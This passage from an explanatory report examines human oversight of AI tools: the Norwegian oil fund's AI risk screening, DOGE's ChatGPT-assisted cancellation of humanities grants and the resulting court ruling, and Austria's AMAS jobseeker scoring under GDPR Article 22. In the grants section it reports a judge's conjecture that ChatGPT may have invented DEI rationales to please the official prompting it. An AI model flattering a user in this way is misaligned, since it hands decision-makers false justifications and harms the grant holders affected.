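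The fund also uses AI to advise on when to trade, to lower its transaction costs. The chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told parliament's finance committee that trading costs had fallen by 30% between 2023 and 2025, a saving of 4.8 billion kroner. AI was a significant part of the measures behind this, but not the only one (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). The fund makes nearly 200,000 trades a day, according to Newsbomb, a Greek news site summarising a New Yorker profile of Tangen. If all 700 employees did nothing else, each would have to check almost 300 a day. People can't judge the timing of each trade, so human review must work differently here, for example by setting limits and studying average costs.

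### Few published figures on errors

NBIM publishes how many companies it analysed through each kind of monitoring in 2025 and how often it then sold the shares or declined to buy them.

| Monitoring process | Companies analysed | Sold or not bought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before a company joins the index | 423 | 17 | 4% |
| Quarterly review | 695 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Daily monitoring of news | 200 | 18 | 9% |
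| Studies of particular markets or sectors | 281 | 22 | 8% |

These proportions are not error rates. When staff analysed a company and kept its shares, the warning may have been false, or they may have found a real problem and raised it with management. NBIM held such talks with 73 companies as a result of its monitoring. The figures also include cases that did not begin with a language model's flag. The chapter on risk monitoring does not give the number of AI flags or the rate of false or missed warnings, and it does not describe the logs the fund keeps. It names Patrick du Plessis as global head of risk monitoring but does not name an owner for any particular tool.

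Since 2012 the fund has made 633 decisions to sell or avoid a company because of such risks, and has reversed 39 of them, 14 in 2025. A reversal could mean that the original decision was a mistake or that the company has since improved, which NBIM says can be a reason to reverse. The count does not separate the two.

Share prices are no better as a test of the flags. One of NBIM's success stories is a steel producer whose shares it sold in 2018 over safety and environmental failures. For the first few years the shares matched the market and then slightly beat it, so the sale seemed to have left the fund no better off, or even worse off. By 2025 the fund was 115 million kroner better off than if it had kept the shares. A sale based on a false report could turn out just as well if the company later lost a large customer.

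The evidence for the fund's productivity gains is also weak. Tangen told the committee in May 2026 that an internal survey already showed a gain of more than 20%, the fund's target. Digi.no's *Tangen skrøt av stor KI-effekt* reported that his deputy, Trond Grande, later told a seminar that the number was not very scientific and was more of an ambition. The fund had asked employees to estimate the effect themselves, and their estimates do not measure how often a summary was wrong.

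Employees also have a reason to speak well of the tools. Tangen has said that staff who avoid AI will never get a promotion, according to cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*. This does not require staff to agree with the tools, since an analyst can use one every day and still reject half its flags. But analysts can reject flags more easily in an organisation that counts doing so as part of good work, and NBIM has published nothing about how it treats rejections.

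### What 421 flags would mean

An illustrative calculation shows why the human check matters so much. Suppose 1% of the about 7,200 companies in the fund's portfolio have a serious problem, and the tool catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The number of companies comes from the fund, but the percentages are invented.

Then 72 companies have a serious problem, and the tool flags about 65 of them. It also flags about 356 of the other 7,128 companies. Staff receive about 421 flags, and only 15% of them are right. Most are wrong because the tool flags one in twenty sound companies, and sound companies far outnumber those with a serious problem.

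Catching all 72 problems would hardly help the analysts, because 83% of the tool's flags would still be false. Cutting the share of sound companies it wrongly flags from 5% to 1% would help far more, since about half the flags would then be right. The result also depends on which companies the tool screens. Among 400 new companies of which 5% had a serious problem, the original tool would raise about 37 flags, and 18 of them would be right. Parliament could therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure without also knowing how many flags the tool raised and what kind of companies it screened.

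Suppose the analysts confirm 60 of the 65 true flags and the fund sells its shares in every company they confirm. If they also confirm 5% of the false flags, the fund sells its shares in 18 sound companies, and 23% of its sales are mistakes. If they confirm 20% of the false flags, it sells its shares in 71 sound companies, and more than half its sales are mistakes. The software is the same in both cases. Checking all 421 flags at four hours each would take one analyst about 225 working days, so a manager could determine how good the check is by choosing how many people do it. The experiments on machine recommendations test how well people catch such errors.

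NBIM says AI is particularly useful for researching smaller companies in emerging markets, where the only reports may be in small local-language outlets. Flags on these companies are probably also the hardest for analysts to check. An analyst can check a flag on a large American bank against dozens of other sources, but for a furniture maker that appears in a single regional newspaper, she may have only the article and may need another program to translate it.

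### Who answers to whom

The analyst answers to her department's managers, and through them to the chief executive of NBIM. He answers to the Executive Board of Norges Bank, the central bank. The board appoints him and is responsible for managing the fund. The bank's governor chairs the board but does not run the fund day to day. The Ministry of Finance issues the fund's mandate and sets its benchmark index. In Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026), Grande called these rules, together with the Executive Board's own risk limits, the main constraint on how far the fund can depart from the market.

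Parliament monitors the fund in two main ways. The minister reports on it in an annual white paper, and the bank's Supervisory Council, which oversees the Executive Board, reports to parliament at least once a year. Members of parliament can also question the managers directly, as they could in May 2026, when Tangen appeared before the finance committee with the governor.

The Norges Bank Supervisory Council's *Report for 2025* (2026) sets out what the council can examine. The council receives the minutes of every Executive Board meeting, approves the accounts and appoints the external auditor. It may inspect the processes and documents on which the board's discretion rests, but it may not review how the board uses that discretion. The council could ask whether somebody reviewed an AI flag and what that person had read. Whether the fund should have sold the shares is a matter of judgement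 outside its remit.

The bank has three lines of control. Department managers control the risks in their own work, separate staff for risk, compliance and security check them, and internal audit examines both. NBIM treats AI as an ordinary operational risk within this system. It rates the risk as moderate, with considerable uncertainty, and lists data quality and dependence on outside companies among the weak points. The council says it is concerned about the risks and has asked for a presentation on how the bank uses AI.

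A recent dispute suggests that having the right documents may not be enough. In 2024 consultants working for the Supervisory Council reviewed the fund's investments in Israel and concluded that the bank was following its mandate. After the bank took new measures in August 2025, the council asked why nobody had told it during the review how much freedom the bank apparently had to sell shares over such risks. The council had always had the power to ask about this but had not known to. The bank replied that the rules had not changed and that managing the fund had always involved judgement, but it conceded that it might not have explained this well enough.

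The Executive Board may have a similar problem with technology. Advisense, a consultancy that reviewed the bank's IT governance for the council, noted that NBIM's reports to the board lacked the detail needed to follow progress towards its strategic goals. It suggested that the board consider an IT committee. The board had no plans for one and preferred to cover IT in its regular reporting.

### One false flag

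Suppose one of the 356 false flags concerns a furniture maker worth 300 million dollars. A regional newspaper has reported that a court cleared the company of using forced labour. The program's English summary describes the charges but leaves out the verdict. An analyst confirms that the article exists and names the right company. A portfolio manager then sells the fund's 1.5% holding for 4.5 million dollars, and the shares rise by a fifth over the next year.

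If a colleague discovers the mistake, the analyst has to explain to her manager why she did not read the whole article. The head of risk monitoring has to explain to the chief executive how the fund tests the summaries and how many flags each analyst handles. The chief executive would answer to the Executive Board, but the board deals with matters of principle and leaves operational decisions to NBIM. The board would probably see a single sale of this size, if at all, as part of a figure in a risk report. The board's minutes would then contain nothing to prompt a question from the Supervisory Council. Anthropic's model may have written the summary, but the company is not part of this chain of accountability, so NBIM would have to seek any explanation through its contract.

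The loss is 900,000 dollars, or about 0.00004% of the fund, which is too small to notice in the annual return. The sale would add one to the number of companies that NBIM reports having sold that year, probably under human rights, the category for 19 of its 58 decisions in 2025. According to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025*, an external auditor verifies the information on responsible investment in the central bank's annual report. However, an auditor can confirm that the fund made 58 such decisions without testing whether the newspaper article supported one of them.

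The furniture maker might notice that a shareholder had left, but it would have no reason to suspect that a program was involved. A journalist could request the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The bank would then have to decide how much of the file concerned its "business affairs". In 2025, the Executive Board was still considering clearer guidance on that term.

A missed warning is easier to discover than a mistaken sale. If the tool overlooks a company that uses forced labour, a newspaper or charity may expose the company and ask why the Norwegian state owns its shares. Managers who expect criticism only for missed cases have a reason to set the tool to flag more companies, which leaves analysts less time for each.

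### The separate track for ethics

The sales described so far are risk-based divestments, which NBIM makes for financial reasons. Norway has a second procedure for companies whose products or conduct the state considers unacceptable. Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics, an independent body appointed by the Ministry of Finance, investigated such companies and recommended that the fund exclude them or place them under observation, and the Executive Board made the decision. For companies with large coal businesses, NBIM made the recommendation instead.

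This procedure was much slower and more open. The council spent months or years on an investigation and published its full reasoning once the fund had sold, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The company and other investors could then read the case against it. The public could also see when the board disagreed, because the bank's press releases announced exceptions such as the decision to keep the mining company Rio Tinto and press it to improve. The Supervisory Council still wanted a fuller explanation of such decisions. Its staff found that the bank followed the recommendation in 23 of 28 cases (82%) concerning a company's conduct between January 2023 and October 2025. No comparable figure exists for the flags from NBIM's software.

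Parliament suspended the procedure after the US government protested against the fund's sale of its shares in Caterpillar, an American manufacturer. The fund had sold them over the use of Caterpillar's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The Norwegian government denied that fear of upsetting the United States was the reason for the suspension. Under interim guidelines of 7 November 2025, Norges Bank may lift old exclusions but may not decide on new ones. The Council on Ethics can still tell the bank which companies it should raise problems with. NBIM can also still make risk-based sales, because it classes them as investment decisions. It can therefore sell a company's shares over forced labour if it regards that as a financial risk, but without a published recommendation from the council.

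A government committee delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026, according to Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that the proposals would give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies. The Council on Ethics would still analyse serious violations but could no longer recommend exclusions. Its chair, Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted this, because the council would become an advisory group without power, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government expects to present its own plan in spring 2027. If it follows the committee, more of the work on misconduct will move to Norges Bank, which uses AI screening, and the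 public may lose the detailed reasons it used to receive.

### Decisions that agents may take later

At a seminar on 24 March 2026, Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, said he expected the fund to trust an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps on its own, with some limited decisions one day, while staff would "just monitor what it does" (Geo News, 2026). The fund was moving in that direction but was not there yet, and officials said the tools still made errors. Tangen said that other investment firms had automated their decisions but that his had not, and that as a long-term investor it was under less pressure to do so. Geo News described the use of AI to analyse when to trade as an exception.

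Neither man said which decisions would count as limited or how few errors would be enough. The promise to review the information before every investment or risk decision cannot cover a decision that an agent makes alone. Staff would instead review a sample, or react when something looked odd. An agent might sell the furniture maker's shares before anyone opened the article. The chief executive would still answer for the sale, but because no analyst would have approved it, he would have to defend the agent's limits and the tests the agent had passed. In his statement to parliament six weeks later, Tangen described AI as a tool that helps people do their jobs better and did not mention agents that make decisions.

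Other state investors also seem to use AI mostly for reading. The asset manager Invesco interviewed senior staff at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks for its annual survey. According to Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing* (2026), research and summarising information were by far the most common uses, and far fewer institutions used AI to build portfolios or carry out trades. Norway's screening is therefore close to common practice, while its use of AI in trading is more unusual. The institutions described their own habits, and Invesco has a commercial interest in these clients. The survey is useful for comparing one use with another, but it cannot show whether a human reviewer would have found a mistake.

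CPP Investments, which invests the money of Canada's public pension plan, has gone further, at least in trials, where its AI agents could handle key investment tasks from start to finish, according to the investment site Top1000funds in *NBIM on AI cultural and organisational integration* (2025). Jon Webster, the chief operating officer, said that tight governance and the right human oversight made the difference between breakthroughs and mistakes. Such a trial is a good opportunity to count the mistakes, because people can do the same task separately and compare the results before any money moves.

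## United States: humanities grants sorted with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and exhibitions. In early April 2025 the holders of more than 1,400 of its grants received letters ending their funding. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Donald Trump had set up in January, had drawn up the list of grants to end, partly by using the chatbot ChatGPT. Unlike the furniture maker in the Norwegian example, who would never have learned why a shareholder left, the grant holders knew what they had lost, and they sued.

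Their lawsuits revealed the prompt, the chatbot's answers and the officials' emails, and four officials testified under oath. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, brought this evidence together in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 7 May 2026. She put the value of the cancelled grants at more than $100 million. DOGE claimed savings of $163 million, and Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* gives $175 million. The figures may differ because some count whole awards and others only the unpaid part.

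### How the list came together

Expert panels and NEH staff first assess each proposal. By law, the chair then normally decides on applications after hearing from a council of private citizens. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs followed the council more than 90% of the time. He could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in roughly twenty years at the agency, involving recipients who had broken the terms.

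In January and February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection between these subjects and the grants awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable. They did not cancel any grants in this first review.

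On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities. On the same day, according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, the agency's chair left at Trump's direction, and its general counsel, Michael McDonald, became acting chair. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on grants before joining the administration. Before the meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

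Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He submitted 1,162 descriptions this way, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS AHA MLA Lawsuit Discovery Materials*. That list of exhibits gives a longer version of the prompt, which also told the chatbot not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". This instruction would have made the answers sound less mechanical without making them more accurate.

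Fox put the answers in a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI. The lists went to McDonald.

The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. The court counted 1,057 cancelled grants that DOGE had classed as DEI, which leaves roughly 420 that lost their funding without that label. A "Yes" was enough to end a grant, but grants without one could also be cancelled. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they wanted to cancel any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

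### Three disputed answers

One grant supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath, saying that the film focused on "a singular race". McDonald testified that he disagreed. Both men had the same facts about the film but disagreed about what DEI means. Fox had never defined the term for ChatGPT.

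Another project would have digitised old medical books with movable paper flaps so that readers could still use the flaps on a screen. ChatGPT answered that the project addressed a gap in digitisation practices and so promoted inclusivity. McDonald testified that this mischaracterised the grant. Here the mistake was in the answer itself, and someone could have caught it by comparing the answer with the project's description.

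The third, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT's answer began with "Yes", summarised the description fairly accurately and ended with the hashtag "#DEI". The summary contains no reason for the "Yes", but someone reading a spreadsheet with more than a thousand rows could easily mistake it for one.

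McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. This is conjecture, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers, since a great many humanities projects relate to some group or culture "at all". DOGE could have checked by adding a definition of DEI, running the same descriptions again and asking two people to classify a sample without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

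### What the officials said under oath

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step" and said he had used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. Asking for reasons in this way tends to produce supporting arguments whether or not the grant fits. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which he had read a "DEI" rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had looked at each grant's description, size and unpaid balance. They did not read the applications or visit the projects' websites. He said their choice of grants to flag reflected their own view. He also described using "pressure tactics" to speed things up. On 31 March Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House.

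McDonald said in his deposition that he had been "the final decider". But on 1 April 2025 he had written to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, adding, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation. McDonald also said he had not known that ChatGPT was used and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

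McDonald did have some part in the process. According to both associations' exhibit lists, he and Wolfson produced a spreadsheet recommending "grants to keep". This supports the government's account a little, since an official who proposes exceptions is doing more than signing off on other people's decisions. But McDonald could not explain why certain grants had survived when similar ones had not, and DOGE was free to ignore his proposals.

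Fox sent the letters from an address outside the agency's email system. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, but he did not type the signature and presumed someone at DOGE had. One version of the letter told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the money would go to the president's agenda. It also claimed that they had failed to comply with the terms of their grants, although DOGE had not checked any recipient's compliance. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Katalin Balog, a philosopher who says her $60,000 fellowship required her to take leave from teaching, lost the part that had not yet been paid. She could not have worked out from such a letter what she would need to disprove.

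### What each side argued

Three scholarly associations brought one lawsuit in May 2025, and the Authors Guild and a group of scholars and writers brought another, which the court combined with the first. The plaintiffs argued that DOGE had no legal power to cancel grants, and that it had punished recipients for their viewpoints and for a perceived link with the Biden administration. They also argued that DOGE had chosen projects to cancel by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, and that the cancellations were arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants one by one.

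The government replied that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced discretionary spending. It cited a federal regulation that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, to the extent the law authorises this, and Supreme Court decisions that the state need not subsidise every kind of protected speech. It said that McDonald had made the final decision and that Fox had used ChatGPT only to highlight the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. It denied that anyone had used classifications based on protected characteristics to cancel grants.

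The government's remaining argument was that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears large contract claims for money against the United States, because the grants were contracts. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had suspended on similar grounds, at least in part, lower-court orders in favour of grant recipients.

The evidence about ChatGPT emerged late. In July 2025 the court suspended the cancellations because it found the free-speech claim likely to succeed, but it was not yet persuaded that DOGE had exceeded its powers. The government had produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision, with nothing in them about ChatGPT, the selection criteria or DOGE's role. After the court ordered a proper search in December, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. In February 2026 the associations asked for sanctions over deleted Signal and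 text messages.

### What the court held and what it left open

McMahon held that DOGE had made the decisions without statutory power to do so. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. Trump's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and they could not have given it more, because a president cannot grant a power that Congress has withheld. McDonald's name on the letters did not make the decisions his. McMahon gave little weight to McDonald's claim that he had made them, because his own email contradicted it.

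She held that cancelling grants for their perceived connection with DEI was viewpoint discrimination and violated the First Amendment. She held that cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden years also violated it, as discrimination by political association. She also found that DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, which breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Fox's keyword list and his testimony about the Colfax film were important evidence. She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but distinguished this from cancelling existing grants because of their ideas.

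The government's brief had described a modest, supporting role for ChatGPT. The judge read this as an attempt to attribute the classification to the software and rejected it. She saw no distinction between ChatGPT and the government, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She did not hold that an agency may never use a chatbot to sort grants. The rulings on authority and viewpoint would have been the same if Fox had typed all 1,162 answers himself.

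The judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations for their decisions. The Authors Guild's side conceded that recent Supreme Court orders appeared to keep that claim out of her court, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The claim would have been the most direct test of whether a one-line chatbot answer can count as a reason, so the ruling offers little guidance on a case in which an agency's lawful head uses the same method with a lawful criterion.

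The order bars the government from "enforcing, implementing, or giving any effect to" the cancellations, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government must withdraw the letters but does not have to pay immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Recipients may still have to go to the Court of Federal Claims to get an order for payment.

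WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal. The American Historical Association's timeline lists no government appeal, but it ends on the day of the ruling. An obvious ground for appeal would be which court should hear such cases. In August 2025, the associations had themselves appealed against the judge's dismissal of their claims about closed programmes and staff cuts. The appeals court refused to speed up that appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

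### A signature without a decision

In the final spreadsheet, a grant appeared with a "Yes" and a reason, as it would if somebody had examined its file and reached a conclusion, but nobody had opened the file. The most important choice was to include the words "at all" in the question, and those words did not appear beside the answers. If Fox had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose, the flap books would probably have been safe. McDonald had chosen neither the question nor the criterion behind it, and he did not know that a chatbot had written the answers.

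Approving a list that others have prepared is normal. NEH chairs accepted at least nine in ten of the council's recommendations, and nobody thought they had given up their authority. They knew how the council worked, experts had read the proposals, and they could refuse any recommendation they objected to. When McDonald objected, DOGE overruled him. Based on the court's findings, he lacked the authority and much of the information that meaningful human involvement requires.

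The judge used the emails and testimony to determine who had controlled the process, so she did not need to divide the decision into human and machine shares. Under European law, a court may also have to ask whether the software's output was itself the decision. The judge's approach is harder to apply where control is spread out, as it is with SKAI, or where the official who signs has skimmed the list and honestly agrees with it. Some proposals would still hold that official responsible.

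The lawsuit had consequences for the decision but almost none for the people behind it. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities and asked the court to undo the cancellations, not to award damages. Both men had to explain themselves under oath, and a court judged what they had done. In March 2026 the court also allowed the associations to put the deposition videos back online, as Law360 reported, so the public could watch the two men answer.

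### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had written a program to find contracts the department could do without. The program gave the model only the opening part of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 of them "munchable". It valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia admitted there had been mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply do what it says.

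The department defended the review as common sense. It had earlier said that the employees responsible for each contract, contracting officials and senior leaders all took part before it cancelled anything. If so, people with authority and knowledge could reject the program's proposals, whereas McDonald could not reject those on DOGE's list. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts. Without the reviewers' reasons for each contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers had rejected the other flags or had not yet reached them.

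## Austria: when a jobseeker score counts as the decision

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), advises unemployed people and pays for courses and other help. In 2016 it began developing software to estimate each person's chances of finding a job and propose how much help to give them. A trial began in November 2018, and the AMS planned to make the software compulsory for its counsellors from January 2021. The data protection authority banned the software before then, and the legal dispute over the ban lasted five years.

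In the humanities case, the American judge could tell from emails and testimony who had controlled the list of grants. The Austrian courts had to judge a system that had never gone into regular use, working from the software's design and the instructions to counsellors. They had to apply a European rule against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The instructions gave counsellors the last word, so the courts had to decide whether a score that a counsellor may overrule can still count as the decision.

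### Three groups of jobseekers

The AMS called the software AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". It used each person's age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation and work history, according to a judgment of Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). It also used the state of the regional job market and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

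The software used coarse categories. Answers for clients, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, listed three age bands, three citizenship groups (Austria, the EU and everywhere else) and two kinds of occupation, production and services. Work history covered the previous four years. The software left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, although a counsellor might learn about any of these in the first conversation.

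AMAS predicted a person's chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months and for at least 180 days in the next two years. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) reconstructs from official documents how these predictions were used to group people and what each group would receive.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
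| A (high) | 66% or more within seven months | Fewer programmes, because these people would probably find work anyway |
| B (medium) | Everyone else | Most of the spending on courses and other programmes |
| C (low) | 25% or less within two years | Fewer AMS programmes, and supervision by an outside organisation |

People under 25 would have kept full support whatever their group. Among older jobseekers, someone with a 25% chance and someone with a 26% chance are in practically the same position, but only the second would have stayed in the group that received most of the courses.

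The AMS argued that expensive programmes did little for groups A and C. But a person's chance of finding a job does not show how much a course would improve that chance. A course that raises one person's chances from 20% to 35% does more good than one that raises another's from 50% to 55%. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones. Moving money between these groups would not have brought the expected savings, even if every prediction had been right.

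### How sex and age moved the score

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents a simplified version of the model that its developers published. This version adds up a number for each of a person's characteristics and converts the total, z, into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In the seven-month prediction, being a woman lowered the total by 0.14, and being 50 or over lowered it by 0.70 compared with being under 30.

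Suppose a man of 27 has a total of about 0.75, which gives him a predicted chance of 68% and puts him in group A. A woman of the same age with an identical record has a total of 0.61 and a chance of 65%, just below the threshold for group A. A man of 52 with the same record has a chance of 51%. At this end of the scale, a lower score would have brought more help, because it moved people from group A to group B.

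A deduction for being a woman could help some women get a course, but it could also make others lose access to one. If the two-year prediction made a similar deduction for women, a man with a 26% chance would stay in group B, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 23% chance and fall into group C.

Care duties lowered the score only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that, in the data, such duties hardly affected men's job prospects. More generally, the AMS argued that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues objected that a group with poor chances could receive less support, find less work and get even lower scores when the AMS updated the model with new data. They acknowledged that counsellors could interrupt this cycle by departing from the scores.

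These two numbers do not give the full effect of being a woman or being over 50. In an answer published by epicenter.works, the employment service (AMS) said that past employment had the strongest influence on the score. Another document in the same collection describes a fuller model with 371 terms, many of them for combinations of characteristics such as sex, age and education, so the deduction for a woman could depend on her age or health. The whole system had 96 separate models by Allhutter and colleagues' count, because the AMS recalculated the chances as a case went on and treated people with incomplete records separately.

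### Accuracy

The developers reported that 80 to 84% of the people the model put in group A belonged there, and 81 to 91% of those it put in group C. They gave no such figure for group B. The AMS said it had set the thresholds so that most mistakes would put people in B, where they would get more support rather than less.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, evaluated the published model on 30% of the cases in a dataset of 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. The model misclassified about a third of the cases it was evaluated on, and half of the jobseekers it placed in the high-chance group did not find enough work to meet the AMS's criterion.

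Among people who did not find enough work, the model wrongly rated women's chances as high more often than men's, by 19 percentage points. Being a woman lowered the score by 0.14, but other characteristics can outweigh that deduction. Women in this sample also found work more often than men. The test covered only about 200 young people, all in a group that would have kept full support anyway, so it is better evidence about the quality of the predictions than about who would have lost help.

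### The counsellor's last word

A binding AMS guideline required counsellors to discuss the estimate with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide on the group themselves. The social affairs ministry's leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), also described the software as proposing a group. After public criticism, the developers called the score a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first opinion. The head of the AMS expected counsellors to correct the system's weaknesses and consider factors it could not measure, such as motivation.

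Training slides from April 2020, which epicenter.works (2020) also published, set out two exceptions. Counsellors did not decide a jobseeker's group when an AMS rule already fixed it, as it did for young people and people with a promised job. They also did not decide it when a further step, the "perspectives check", produced a different result from theirs, so on this wording a disagreement could take away their final say.

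Time also limited counsellors' freedom to overrule the score. Counselling sessions in Austria were already comparatively short, and the ministry expected the system to save staff and money. A counsellor who overruled the score had to explain why to the jobseeker, so accepting it was quicker. The AMS would have found it easier to make the savings if counsellors rarely overruled the score.

### The ban and the first ruling

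In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority acted on its own initiative, so no jobseeker had to complain first. It gave two main reasons. First, the scores created new information about people, which in its view required explicit permission in a statute. Second, it considered that the system made automated decisions, because some counsellors might simply adopt the score despite internal instructions.

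The federal administrative court annulled the ban in December 2020. It held that the AMS could already assess people's chances from the same data and did not need a special law to do so with software. In its view, the European rule covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and the counsellors had the final say. The authority had warned that short sessions would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court treated this as a separate question about whether the AMS enforced its instructions, and did not examine it.

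The court did not check whether the person instructed to decide would have time to do so. Lack of time was the main practical danger, because almost any organisation can write an instruction that a person must decide.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

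Such decisions are unlawful in principle, even if nobody objects. Article 22 allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits them and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, are subject to tighter limits.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by asking an employee to approve each result (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks. It argued, in effect, that the bank makes the decision and the agency only supplies information. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan almost every time.

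The Court of Justice read the first condition broadly and held that producing the score can itself be a decision. The second condition was met because software had calculated the score. The third was met because the bank drew strongly on the score and a refusal seriously affects the applicant. A bank employee signed the refusal, but this did not change the result because the score, which counted as the decision, had already been produced.

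The court was concerned that there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then not have to explain to the applicant how it had calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know.

### Back to the Austrian courts

The supreme administrative court had waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled on AMAS two weeks later. It rejected most of the data protection authority's other arguments. The AMS gave advice as a service and could not compel anyone when it did so, so a stricter Austrian rule on state authorities did not apply. The law on the employment service also described the service's tasks and data clearly enough to justify processing the data in general.

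The authority won on Article 22, however. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that an AMAS score could count as a decision even though counsellors had the final say, provided that it largely determined the jobseeker's group. The instructions and training might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered, how much weight they gave them, or how they were supposed to use the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled its ruling and ordered it to hold a hearing.

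The supreme court found nothing in the employment service law that permitted automated decisions of this kind. AMAS was therefore unlawful if the score was decisive and no other law allowed such decisions.

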